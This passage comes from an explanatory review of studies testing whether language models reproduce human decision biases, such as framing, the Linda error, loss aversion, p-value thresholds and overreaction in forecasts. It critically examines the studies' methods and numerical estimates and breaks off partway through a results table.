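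Newer models showed less framing and anchoring but much stronger loss aversion. This broadly agrees with the trends Bini and colleagues found. Valuing a share and recognizing that the two descriptions of the bond are equivalent are matters of belief, whereas loss aversion is a preference. Schmitt reports the direction of these changes but not their size.

*Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2025) tested 23 models and found more pronounced biases in those trained specially for finance. Inheritance from training text could explain this if financial writing is full of investors' mistakes, but specialised models can also differ from general ones in other ways.

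*Artificial Finance* (2025) put standard questions about financial decisions to seven models and compared their answers with those of people from many cultures. The models' answers mostly formed a separate group from the human ones, and looked more like calculations of probability than like human intuition. These findings may be compatible with the results above, though they seem to contradict them, because a model can make quite different choices about risk from most people and still change its answer when someone rewords the question.

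### Questions the models have seen before

Psychologists and economists have discussed most of these sixteen questions in print for decades, so the questions and their usual answers are almost certainly in the training text. Recalling these discussions could be enough to produce the main results of Bini and colleagues. Writing about the Linda question explains why the popular answer is wrong, while writing about the gift questions mostly reports which options people chose. A model that only recalled this writing would tend to answer the belief questions correctly and the preference questions as people do, and a larger model with better recall would show both patterns more strongly.

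Imperatrice and colleagues tested whether a model that answers questions well still does so when the wording changes. They studied Jev, which TypeSafe AI built to make quick decisions inside other software. Jev reads a question and a list of options and gives each option a probability, but it doesn't write text, so it may behave differently from a chat assistant. The researchers collected 41,500 responses in September and October 2026, making this one of the most recent tests.

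On the original question testing for the Linda error, Jev chose the correct statement in all 500 responses. On an edited version with the same logical structure, it chose the wrong one in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. The researchers then wrote 30 more versions that varied the subject, wording and language. Jev was wrong in 54% of its 15,000 responses to them.

Imperatrice and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show Jev had simply memorised the original. Jev was always right on eleven of the new versions and always wrong on nine, so it could apply the rule to some questions it had not seen. The versions also differed in how plausible the extra detail was, which could have made some harder. But anyone who had tested only the famous question would have concluded that Jev never makes this error.

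Rewording hurt performance much less on other questions. Jev correctly answered three adapted puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem every time. In all 2,000 responses, across the original and edited versions, it also refused to put more money into a bad project, whether or not it had already spent money on it.

Jev's probabilities varied more than its choices. On the original framing question, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave the risky option by an average of 34 percentage points, the same direction in which people shift. On the edited question, the same change lowered it by about 11 points. Jev nearly always chose the certain option anyway, so a study of its choices alone would have missed both effects. One pair of questions is weak evidence, but it suggests that familiarity can make a model look more human as well as more rational.

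The effect of past spending did persist after rewording. Money already spent raised the probability of investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original version, and from 0% to about 9% in the edited one. There was also a weak anchoring effect. In an earlier experiment, legal professionals gave average sentences of 5.28 months after a dice roll of 3 and 7.81 months after a roll of 9. In Jev's version of the task, the figures were 6.25 and 6.55 months, a difference about an eighth as large as the human one.

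Other researchers have avoided the famous questions by writing new ones. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports over 2.8 million responses from 45 models to 220 scenarios, which researchers developed with psychologists to cover eight biases. The responses matched the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. The errors therefore don't depend on recognising a famous question, though they are far from universal on new ones. Bini and colleagues also found their two trends in forecasting and investment tasks with newly generated charts, so recall of the sixteen questions can't explain those results.

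### A hundred answers from one model

Bini and colleagues treat each reply as if it came from a separate participant. But a hundred replies from one model to one prompt come from the same program and training, so they show how reliably that model gives a particular answer to that prompt. They are little evidence of how it would answer a different wording, and no evidence of how other models would answer.

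In the Jev results, accuracy on two of the new versions of the Linda question went from 0% to 100% when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. A study using only one order would have had 250 identical responses and a tiny p-value, but its conclusion would have depended on which order it used.

Order could matter for the gift questions too, since the sure option was option B in both parts. Llama 3 70B chose B every time, which counts as perfectly rational, but a model that favoured the second option would have done the same. When Bini and colleagues estimated the trends across models, they allowed for answers to the same question being related. This is better than counting every reply as independent, but there are still only six preference questions to generalise from. Adding more questions and wordings would help more than adding replies.

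### An error that experts make

In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) studied a mistake common among experts. Researchers often report a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one they observed if there were no real difference. By convention, they call a result "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. Many then treat a p-value just below 0.05 as proof of an effect and one just above it as proof of no effect, although 0.049 and 0.051 are almost the same evidence.

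One of their questions describes a study in which patients in group A lived for 8.2 months on average and those in group B for 7.5. It asks which group lived longer on average. The p-value is irrelevant, since 8.2 is larger than 7.5 whatever it is, but earlier work by McShane and Gal had found that researchers were much more likely to answer correctly when it was below 0.05. McShane and colleagues gave the question to twelve models in August and September 2024. In one version, these models gave the correct answer this many times out of 100:

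| Model | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 94 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from always right to always wrong when the p-value changed by 0.002. When each answer option began with a phrase limiting it to the people in the study, the model was right every time, though that phrase had made little difference to human researchers. The model's error therefore looks like the researchers' error but responds differently to changes in wording.

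A second question gives recovery rates of 52% with drug A and 44% with drug B, and asks which drug is more likely to help a new patient. If both drugs seemed equally good beforehand, the probability that A is better is one minus half the p-value, or 97.55% at a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051. The answer should therefore be the same at both p-values, although it could reasonably be that the study is inconclusive. Every version of ChatGPT tested changed its answer. More of the models did well on a third question, which asked which drug they would recommend. The human researchers had also done better when the question was about a decision.

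Claude 3 Haiku did well on all three questions in their original wording, so Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) goes too far in reporting that every model showed a systematic inability to interpret basic results. Haiku's success may be partly luck, though, because the correct answer was always option A, which would help any model that leans towards the first option.

Newer models did not reliably do better. OpenAI's o3 Mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, switched its answers at 0.05 on both drug questions. McShane told Kellogg Insight that newer and larger models may imitate human writing more closely, including its mistakes. The results for the three Claude models in the table fit this suggestion, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o Mini answered the survival question almost perfectly.

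McShane and colleagues also tried adding a principle from the American Statistical Association, which warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. With the principle added, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score at a p-value of 0.051 in the version above fell from 100 to 0. They suggest that mentioning thresholds may have increased their influence on the model's answers. They also ran a few trials with no p-value in the question, and GPT-4o still wrote that the statistical significance of the difference was not reported.

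## Estimated preferences and how much they vary

A single question can show that a model makes a human error, but not how strong the underlying preference is. For example, the human-like answer to a 50-50 bet to win $110 or lose $100 is to turn it down, but so would anyone who weights losses even slightly more than 1.1 times as heavily as gains. To measure strength, economists collect many choices from the same subject, fit a utility function to them, and compare its parameters with people's.

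### From choices to parameters

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory, a gain of x has a value of x^α and a loss of x has a value of −λx^β. If α and β are below 1, as in the square-root example about the gifts, a person is risk averse about gains and prefers to gamble when facing a sure loss. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. For their human participants, α and β were about 0.88 and λ was about 2.25.

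When α and β are both 1, a person should accept an even bet if the gain is more than λ times the loss, so λ is the ratio of gain to loss at which they are indifferent. Yechiam and Tarabeih offered models a gain of $6 against losses that rose in whole dollars. If an agent accepts a $4 loss and refuses a $5 loss, its λ is somewhere between 6/5 and 6/4, and they take the midpoint:

λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

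The losses change in steps of a dollar, which is coarse for bets this small. An agent with no loss aversion is indifferent when the gain and loss are both $6. The formula gives 1.10 if the agent refuses that bet but accepts a $5 loss, and 0.93 if it accepts that bet but refuses a $7 loss. GPT-4o averaged 1.09 when its prompt contained no research on loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret this as a very minor bias, but it could equally reflect no bias.

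Estimating λ requires bets that combine a gain with a loss. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out that when every outcome is a loss, the choices determine only the product of λ and a second parameter, which measures how decisively the subject chooses.

To measure inequity aversion, researchers use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a pool of money, and the other accepts or rejects. If they reject, both get nothing. In the standard model, a player who receives x while the other receives y has a utility of

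U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

Here a is envy, the dislike of having less than the other player, and b is guilt, the dislike of having more. Suppose a responder will accept no less than s out of a pool of P. At that offer, accepting is worth the same as getting nothing, so s − a(P − 2s) = 0 and a = s/(P − 2s). A responder who insists on at least $3 out of $10 has a = 3/4.

Ross and colleagues estimate guilt as 1 minus the share of the pool that the proposer offers. This is a poor measure, because a proposer who offers nothing gets the highest possible guilt score, 1, while one who offers half gets 0.5. Proposers may also be generous only because they fear rejection.

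### Estimates from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a budget task and scored its choices for consistency. A score of 1 means that the choices fit some utility function exactly, and a score of 0.95 means that shrinking the budgets by 5% would remove the contradictions between choices. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people, but it did worse when it had to pick from a list of options instead of naming an amount.

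*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994, whether they were dividing points between two risky accounts or with another player. On the risky accounts, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 0.953 and 0.980, while human averages in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. When the researchers put all 25 questions into one prompt, the small models' scores fell to 0.841 and 0.739, and the large models' scores barely changed. A high score doesn't show what a model prefers, though. For example, an agent that always put every point into the account with the better exchange rate would score 1.

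Ross and colleagues estimated full utility functions in 2024. Of their nine models, six passed the competence test for the ultimatum game, but only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed the one for gambling. Estimated envy was generally lower in the models than in people, and estimated guilt was higher. The two models that passed the gambling test were less loss averse than people. GPT-4 Turbo was risk seeking about losses, as people are, while GPT-4 was risk averse. The gambling prompts stated the expected value of each gamble, which may have led the models to rely on it.

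Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used the same two games with one model in each. Google's Gemma 7B played the ultimatum game and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B made the gambling choices:

| Parameter | Model | Estimate | Typical human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy (a) | Gemma | 0.45 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Guilt (b) | Gemma | 0.54 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
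| Loss aversion (λ) | Qwen | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| Curvature for gains (α) | Qwen | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| Curvature for losses (β) | Qwen | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Corazzini and colleagues conclude that the models have weaker versions of human biases, but the estimates don't support this well. Gemma accepted essentially any positive offer, as a player with no envy would. Its envy estimate is above zero because offers were in whole dollars. With a pool of $4, for instance, a smallest acceptable offer of $1 gives an estimate of 1/(4 − 2) = 0.5. The guilt estimate of 0.54 matches what Ross and colleagues' formula gives for an average offer of about 46%, so it has the same flaw.

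The λ of 1.54 is misleading too. Corazzini and colleagues take it to mean that Qwen needs a gain about 1.5 times as large as the loss, but this would be true only if α and β were equal. With the fitted values, a gain of $100 has a weight of 100^1.06, or about 133, and a loss of $100 has a weight of 1.54 × 100^0.93, or about 113. The loss outweighs an equal gain only below about $28, and six of the seven amounts in the experiment were larger.

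The estimates also depended on whether the prompt gave Qwen a name, an apparently irrelevant detail. When the prompt told it to play as Joseph or as Kelly, λ fell from 1.54 to 0.80 and β from 0.93 to 0.60. The results for the two names were almost identical, so Corazzini and colleagues report that gender made no difference. The function also fitted the choices about losses poorly when the prompt included a name.

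### Reading preferences from a model's internal scores

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives a more direct way to estimate a model's preferences. Before producing a word, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every word it could produce. If the logits for answering "A" and "B" are u_A and u_B, and the temperature is T, the odds of A against B are e^((u_A − u_B)/T).

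Economists have used the same formula for human choices since the 1970s. In a random utility model, a person's utility for each option has a stable part and a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the random parts have a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking each option follows exactly this formula. Sampling a model's answer is therefore equivalent to adding Gumbel noise, scaled by the temperature, to each score and picking the highest total. Economists have to infer the stable part of a person's utility from repeated choices, but anyone can read a model's scores directly if its developer has published its weights.

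The equivalence is purely mathematical and would hold even if the scores were nonsense. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behave like utilities. In June 2026 they asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios and to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ (a measure of risk), both in per cent. The utility function was

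V = μ − ρ(μ² + σ²)

where a positive ρ means risk aversion. They estimated ρ from how the gap between the two scores changed with the returns and risks. For the five models whose scores were not public, they estimated it from repeated choices.

Suppose portfolio A has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B has 8% and 20%. The values of μ² + σ² are 125 and 464, so B's extra 3 points of return are worth the risk if ρ is below 3/339, or about 0.0088. All twelve models had a positive ρ, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. By these estimates, Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B would choose A and the other ten would choose B, so the choice of model could change a client's investments. But risk aversion isn't an error, and the experiment had no human participants, so these results alone don't show that the models inherited anything.

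The models passed several tests of consistency. They all favoured portfolios with a higher return and lower risk. They also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that pooling many writers' preferences could produce. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided such cycles in 86% of the relevant cases, and the other models did so in at least 95%.

The models did less well when something irrelevant changed. When options A and B were identical, most models strongly favoured one of the letters. This is harmless in itself, but position also affected choices between different portfolios. Buchanan and Foster showed pairs to the seven open models in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14% of pairs where one portfolio had a higher return and the other had a lower risk. It happened in 42%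 of pairs that were about equally good according to the model's own utility function.

The other failure is a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding a third portfolio that is worse than both A and B should not change the odds of choosing A over B. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored from 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B) down to 0.12 (Gemma 4 31B). A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

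A model that strongly prefers A may still choose it after such a change, so the result is less serious than it sounds. The index also gives lower scores to more decisive models. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of a model to have the same ρ but different strengths of response, the score fell from 0.95 for the least decisive to 0.50 for the most. They conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

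### When the wording changes the estimate

Buchanan and Foster also repeated their estimates with two other wordings of the prompt. One set out the options in a compact list, and the other used full sentences with slightly different words, such as "select" instead of "choose". The returns and risks stayed the same. The table gives ρ multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Original | Compact list | Reworded sentences |
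|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

With the compact list instead of the original wording, Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most risk averse model to almost indifferent to risk. Its ρ fell by a factor of 60, whereas the models differed from each other by less than a factor of four under the original wording. Its new estimate is so close to zero that it no longer clearly shows risk aversion. This change can't be detected from how well the utility function fits, since it explained 89% of the variation in Llama's scores under both wordings.

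A number like this may not measure a preference. People's choices also depend on wording, and their attitudes to risk differ between areas of life, so it would be unreasonable to require perfect stability from a model. A more reasonable requirement is that rewording the prompt should change a model's estimate less than switching to another model does. Gemma 4 comes close to meeting this requirement, and Llama 3.1 8B clearly fails. For a model like Llama, the estimate describes only how it responds to one particular prompt.

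The method probably doesn't cause the instability. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a ρ of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on new pairs of portfolios, so they can recover a stable preference when the model has one, at least with the original wording. The instability fits the idea that a model imitates different writers in different contexts, since a compact list may resemble a different kind of text from a conversational question, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

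Loss aversion also varies between models. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that prospect theory did not describe some models' choices. Among the models it did describe, some had a λ above 1 and others a λ below 1.

### How loss averse are people?

Recent estimates of λ for models are mostly well below 2. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), they range from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.585 for Llama 4 Maverick. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a λ of about 1 in Qwen 3 models that reason before answering. These estimates seem to conflict with Schmitt's report of much stronger loss aversion in newer models, but Schmitt's tests used investment recommendations, while these mostly used simple gambles.

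Whether models are less loss averse than people depends on how loss averse people are. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite three recent analyses that disagree:

| Analysis | Evidence | Average human λ |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2024) | 150 studies | 1.96 |
| Walasek and colleagues (2024) | 17 studies | 1.31 |
| Yechiam and Zeif (2025) | Brown and colleagues' data, limited to bets with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order | 1.07 |

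A model with a λ of 1.3 would be much less loss averse than people by the first estimate, typical by the second, and more loss averse than people by the third. Yechiam co-authored the lowest estimate and has questioned loss aversion for years, so his summary is not neutral. But the lowest estimate uses the same data as the highest, which suggests that much of the disagreement is over which experiments measure λ properly.

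This weakens λ as a test of inheritance. If people's λ is about 2, then a model with a λ of 1 has not inherited a human bias. If it is about 1.07, the human and rational answers are nearly the same, and a model close to 1 could be either imitating people or calculating expected values. The published figure of 2.25 has been well known for decades, so a model that repeated the literature should be near 2, and most of these models are not. However, including such research in the prompt can raise a model's λ.

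### The spread of individual answers

The comparisons so far have been between averages, but people also differ from one another. If a model in effect gives the most common answer among the writers it learned from, its answers should vary less than theirs.

Wang and colleagues measured this with five decisions from economic games, asking each model 100 times per decision. They divided the standard deviation of the answers by the width of the permitted range and averaged the results:

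| Subject | Temperature | Spread | Share of human spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.231 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 0.218 | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.7 | 0.110 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.054 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 13% |

Temperature doesn't explain this pattern, since GPT-4o had the highest temperature but less than a quarter of the human spread. Llama's spread was close to the human one at a lower temperature, but its answers looked less human. In two of the five decisions, its answers failed a test of whether they could pass for a person's.

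In one game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of them contains a hidden bomb. Opening k boxes pays k with a probability of (100 − k)/100, so opening 50 gives the highest average payoff. DeepSeek always opened 50, while people opened fewer on average. DeepSeek also always contributed half its money to a shared fund in another game, where contributing nothing earns a player the most money. It may therefore have opened 50 boxes because it favours half, not because it removed human error as a vote can.

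Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, against three sets of human data. For the economic games, they drew one random answer from a model and one from the human participants, and checked which was more common among people. A model that always gave the most popular human answer could never lose this comparison. Several models did better than people did, because they kept giving popular answers while people often gave unusual ones. But all eight models matched the overall distribution of human answers worse than randomly picked numbers would have, partly because people's answers in some games were close to evenly spread.

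Saxena and colleagues also asked eight models how a household would react if its income rose or fell by 10%. They gave each model 1,000 profiles of real survey respondents, with details such as age, education and income, so the models had good reasons to vary their answers. Six of the eight still matched the human distribution worse than random choice would. Gemini 4 Argon and GLM 5.3 Flash matched it well, so narrow answers are not inevitable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that models become more deterministic as they become more capable, a trend that these two exceptions complicate.

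The third comparison separates two kinds of human variation. In a field experiment, applicants to a call centre chose between a standard job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home, at various wages. An estimated 25% to 30% of them paid no attention and chose at random. As the theory predicts, the language models removed this noise and showed almost no inattention.

Even after Saxena and colleagues corrected for inattention, the share of people choosing the flexible job changed gradually with the wage gap, because some people value working from home more than others. The language models switched abruptly from one job to the other at a particular wage, so their choices lacked both the noise from inattention and the differences in taste found among people.

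*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found a similar narrowing across models, whose attitudes to risk clustered near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. The paper argues that these differences between people are a stable part of personality and predict real outcomes, and suggests that training on human ratings averages them out.

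The prediction that imitation removes noise is therefore only partly right. Models vary less than people and often settle on the popular answer, but much of this narrowing also occurs at a temperature of 1, where imitation alone shouldn't cause it. On preference questions, the narrowing removes variation that isn't error. An investor who consulted one of these models repeatedly would get consistent advice and could easily mistake the consistency for a stable attitude to risk.

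## Forecasts, investments and learning from experience

Forecasting tasks depend less on recall than the classic questions do, and they show how large an error is. In the tasks below, the forecasts do not affect the outcome, unlike in a market, where they help set the price.

### Forecasting a random series

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, asked people to forecast series in which each value depends partly on the one before:

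x(t+1) = μ + ρ x(t) + shock

Here x(t) is the current value, μ is a constant, and the shock is a random number that averages zero. The persistence, ρ, is the share of the current value that carries over to the next one. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 40, the right forecast is 0.2 × 40 = 8. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.6 will forecast 24.

Researchers can estimate the ρ a forecaster has in mind from their forecasts. They plot forecasts made one step ahead against the current values and fit a straight line, whose slope is the perceived persistence. If someone forecasts 24 when the current value is 40 and 12 when it is 20, the slope is 0.6. For forecasts five steps ahead, the slope should be ρ⁵, so researchers take its fifth root.

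When people forecast a series, they overreact to the latest value. Afrouzi and colleagues found that people overreact more when the series is less persistent and when they forecast further ahead.

Bini and colleagues gave this task to the six of their twelve models that could read charts. They generated 100 series at each of six values of ρ from 0 to 1. A model got a chart of the first 40 values and forecast the next two, then got a chart with one more value and forecast again, for five rounds. In the one-step-ahead forecasts, the perceived persistence of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the true ρ. The three smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, overestimated ρ, especially when it was low, as people do.

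The benchmark is demanding because it assumes the forecaster knows ρ, and 40 values give only a rough estimate of it (with a standard error of about 0.16 when ρ is near 0). But the large models had no more data than the small ones, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why only the small ones were wrong.

Five steps ahead, the large models also overestimated persistence, again by more when it was low. This matches the human pattern, but perceived persistence here is a fifth root, which can make a small mistake look large. A forecaster whose five-step forecasts rise by only 1 for every 100 in the current value has a perceived persistence of 0.4. In the example above, the right five-step forecast is about 0.01, and someone who perceives a persistence of 0.6 would forecast 3.1. That difference hardly matters when the shocks have a standard deviation of 20, as they did here.

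In another version, Bini and colleagues told the models the equation and that ρ was between 0 and 1. Similar information had left people's forecasts unchanged, but it made the large models' one-step forecasts worse, and these models began to overestimate persistence as people do. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information can hinder a model. Mentioning the range may instead have drawn the models' estimates of ρ towards its middle, which would raise them when ρ was low. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

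### Investing from a price chart

Bini and colleagues took a second task from an experiment by Bose and colleagues, who showed people a chart of a share's price over a year and asked how much of 1,000 units of money they would invest in the share for the next 12 months. The rest would go into a safe bank account. A chart's visual salience is the average of its daily returns, weighted by an algorithm that predicts where people look, so it is high when the most eye-catching days had large gains. People invested more in shares with high visual salience.

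Each of the same six models was shown 1,000 charts four times. In all three families, the large model's investments rose more with salience than the small model's. For GPT, the difference could be due to chance on one of the two measures of salience. Bini and colleagues count this as another preference that becomes more human-like as models get larger.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. The small models invested less in shares when salience was high, which Bini and colleagues consider rational if other investors overpay for such shares. A large model could therefore look more human than a small one by avoiding these shares less, without favouring them as people do. It is also debatable whether the task measures a preference, because someone may put more money into a share with striking gains out of a belief that the gains will continue.

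### Errors from reading charts

Differences in how well the models read images could explain both tasks' results. A model that reads charts better should forecast better, and it can also respond to visual details that a weaker model can't detect. Random misreadings of the last value wouldn't raise perceived persistence, because they cancel out when researchers fit the line. But a model that can't detect how quickly a series falls back to its average might repeat the last value, which would look like a belief that ρ is 1.

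In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the 40 past values as numbers instead of charts. The model forecast each value twice, first two steps ahead and then one step ahead. For every 10 points it raised its forecast the second time, the outcome fell about 4.6 points further short of the new forecast when the series had no persistence (ρ = 0), and about 2.6 points when ρ was 1. Gao and colleagues conclude that Qwen overreacts, most strongly to the least persistent series, as people do.

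Their measure is a poor guide to the size of the error, though. When ρ is 0, someone with a perceived persistence of p forecasts p²x(t−1) from two steps away and p x(t) from one, although the right forecast is 0 both times. The shortfall per point of revision then works out as

p² / (p² + p⁴) = 1 / (1 + p²)

This is 0.99 for someone who perceives a persistence of 0.1 and 0.55 for someone who perceives 0.9, so the smaller mistake gets the worse score. Forecasts that vary at random would also produce a shortfall. Gao and colleagues also asked for the change from the last value instead of the next value itself, which may have tied the forecasts to the last value.

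Their second experiment gives clearer evidence. They showed Qwen twelve months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, again as numbers without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. If the latest month's return was 10 percentage points higher, the forecast was about 3.9 points higher, a relationship that random variation in the forecasts wouldn't produce.

GPT-4o, one of the small models that overestimated persistence from charts, also gives recent values too much weight when it receives a table of numbers, as the next experiments show. Misreading charts is therefore not the only cause of human-like forecasting errors. But it might still explain why the large models did better, since Bini and colleagues didn't test both large and small models on the task with numbers instead of charts.

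### Forecasting stock returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, compared GPT-4o with people who had competed on the website Forcerank. In each contest, participants ranked ten shares by how well they expected each to do over the next week. For 1,283 contests, the researchers gave GPT-4o the shares' returns over the previous twelve weeks, without the companies' names, and asked it for the same ranking.

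Both people and GPT-4o ranked shares higher if they had recently risen. In fact, shares that had recently done well tended to do slightly worse the next week, so this habit made both sets of rankings worse. GPT-4o relied more heavily on the latest week than people did, as the first row of this table shows:

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the latest week compared with the week before | About 3 times | More than 10 times |
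| Stronger reaction to recent gains or losses | Losses | Gains |
| Share of outcomes inside 80% intervals | 36% | 69% |
| Effect of seeing a chart of returns instead of prices | Lower expectations | Higher expectations |

It would be less fair to compare the overall strength of the reactions, because the human figures average the scores of about 12 people per contest. Averaging pulls them towards the middle of the scale, whereas a single ranking always runs from 1 to 10. People also had other information about the companies.

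GPT-4o's average confidence in its rankings was 0.73, which suggests that it wasn't just using last week's returns to break a tie. It had to rank the shares, so breaking a tie this way would have been harmless if it had treated past returns as useless for predicting future ones, much like picking the known urn twice. Tie-breaking can't explain Qwen's forecasts either, because Qwen could have given every share the same forecast.

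Chen, Green and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o was relying on memorised market outcomes. It put about the same weight on the latest week's returns in simulated contests from after its training data ended as in earlier ones. The results were also very similar when the researchers relabelled the same returns as changes in companies' cash flow. This suggests that the model was applying a general way of continuing a series of numbers, more than a specific belief about shares picked up from investors.

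The researchers then gave GPT-4o twelve months of S&P 500 returns and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. They compared its forecasts with a long-running survey by the American Association of Individual Investors. Both the model and the investors gave the most weight to recent returns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced similar patterns, and their forecasts had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 with GPT-4o's. An investor who consulted all three models would therefore often get the same mistake more than once.

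These results qualify the finding that advanced models mostly form rational beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than any model in Bini and colleagues' tests, and it still extrapolated from recent returns. A model may forecast well when a series follows a simple, stable rule and badly for stock returns, where the pattern is weak and much of what people write about it is wrong.

The intervals in the table test a different bias, overconfidence. Chen, Green and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a share's monthly returns and asked for a range with an 80% chance of containing the next month's return. Over 500 cases, the range contained it 69% of the time. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns would have contained it 78% of the time. The human figure, reported in their paper's 2024 version, comes from a survey of company executives, whose 80% ranges for the market's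 return were right only 36% of the time. That earlier version tested GPT-4o on nearly 10,000 cases and found 77%, so the size of the model's overconfidence is uncertain. It is clearly smaller than the executives', although predicting the market isn't the same task as predicting a single share.

GPT-4o was also too optimistic, as people are in many settings. Its forecasts averaged 2.0% a month, while the past returns it had seen averaged 1.38% and the returns that followed averaged 1.12%. It was overconfident, like the executives, but it responded to the type of chart in the opposite way from people. One model can therefore make both human and non-human errors in the same task.

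### Forecasts from the news

In an account for the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Leland Bybee describes giving GPT-3.5 about 300 headlines a month from *The Wall Street Journal*, one at a time. For each headline, the model predicted whether a measure such as the S&P 500 or industrial production would rise or fall, or answered that it was uncertain. Bybee averaged the answers into a monthly index of the model's expectations.

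The first version of *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) reports that the index rose and fell with surveys of people, including one of individual investors and one of chief financial officers. The index also contained errors similar to those in the surveys. The model's expectations for the stock market tended to be high before low returns, and its forecasts for the economy reacted too little to news, as the average professional forecast does. The match with the surveys persisted for articles from after the model's training period, according to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *What do LLMs expect for the economy?* (2023).

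Bybee traced part of the error about the stock market to GPT-3.5's explanations. The model treated good news about profits as a reason for prices to rise later, although investors who had seen the same news should already have pushed prices up.

This is weaker evidence of inheritance than the experiments with numbers. If headlines are too cheerful after a good year, both readers and a model that judges their tone will be too optimistic. The two would then agree because they received the same misleading information, even if the model had learned no bias in training.

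Chaudhry (2025), in *Bybee 2025 Discussion*, proposes ways to find out where the model's expectations come from. On a standard account of learning, a forecast is

θ × signal + (1 − θ) × prior

where the prior is what the forecaster expected before the news and θ is how much the news counts. A forecast can be too high because the prior is too optimistic or because θ is too large. To measure the prior, Chaudhry suggests giving the model headlines about celebrity gossip, which say nothing about the economy, and making it answer "up" or "down". To see what moves the forecast, researchers could write headlines in which share prices have risen but profits have grown slowly, and then the reverse.

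### Learning from a hundred choices

People also learn from the results of their own decisions. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people and two small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, choose between options A and B 100 times. Neither the people nor the models were told the odds, but after each round they were shown the payoffs of both options.

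The table gives the percentage of rounds in which they chose B. For the models, the first figure is for prompts that restated all earlier results each time, and the second is for an ordinary conversation in which those results appeared only in earlier messages. The last column gives the percentage that would result from a simple rule of choosing whichever option paid more in the previous round and guessing after a tie.

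| Option A | Option B | People | Gemini | GPT | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1, but −10 in 10% of rounds | 71 | 74 / 85 | 90 / 82 | 90 |
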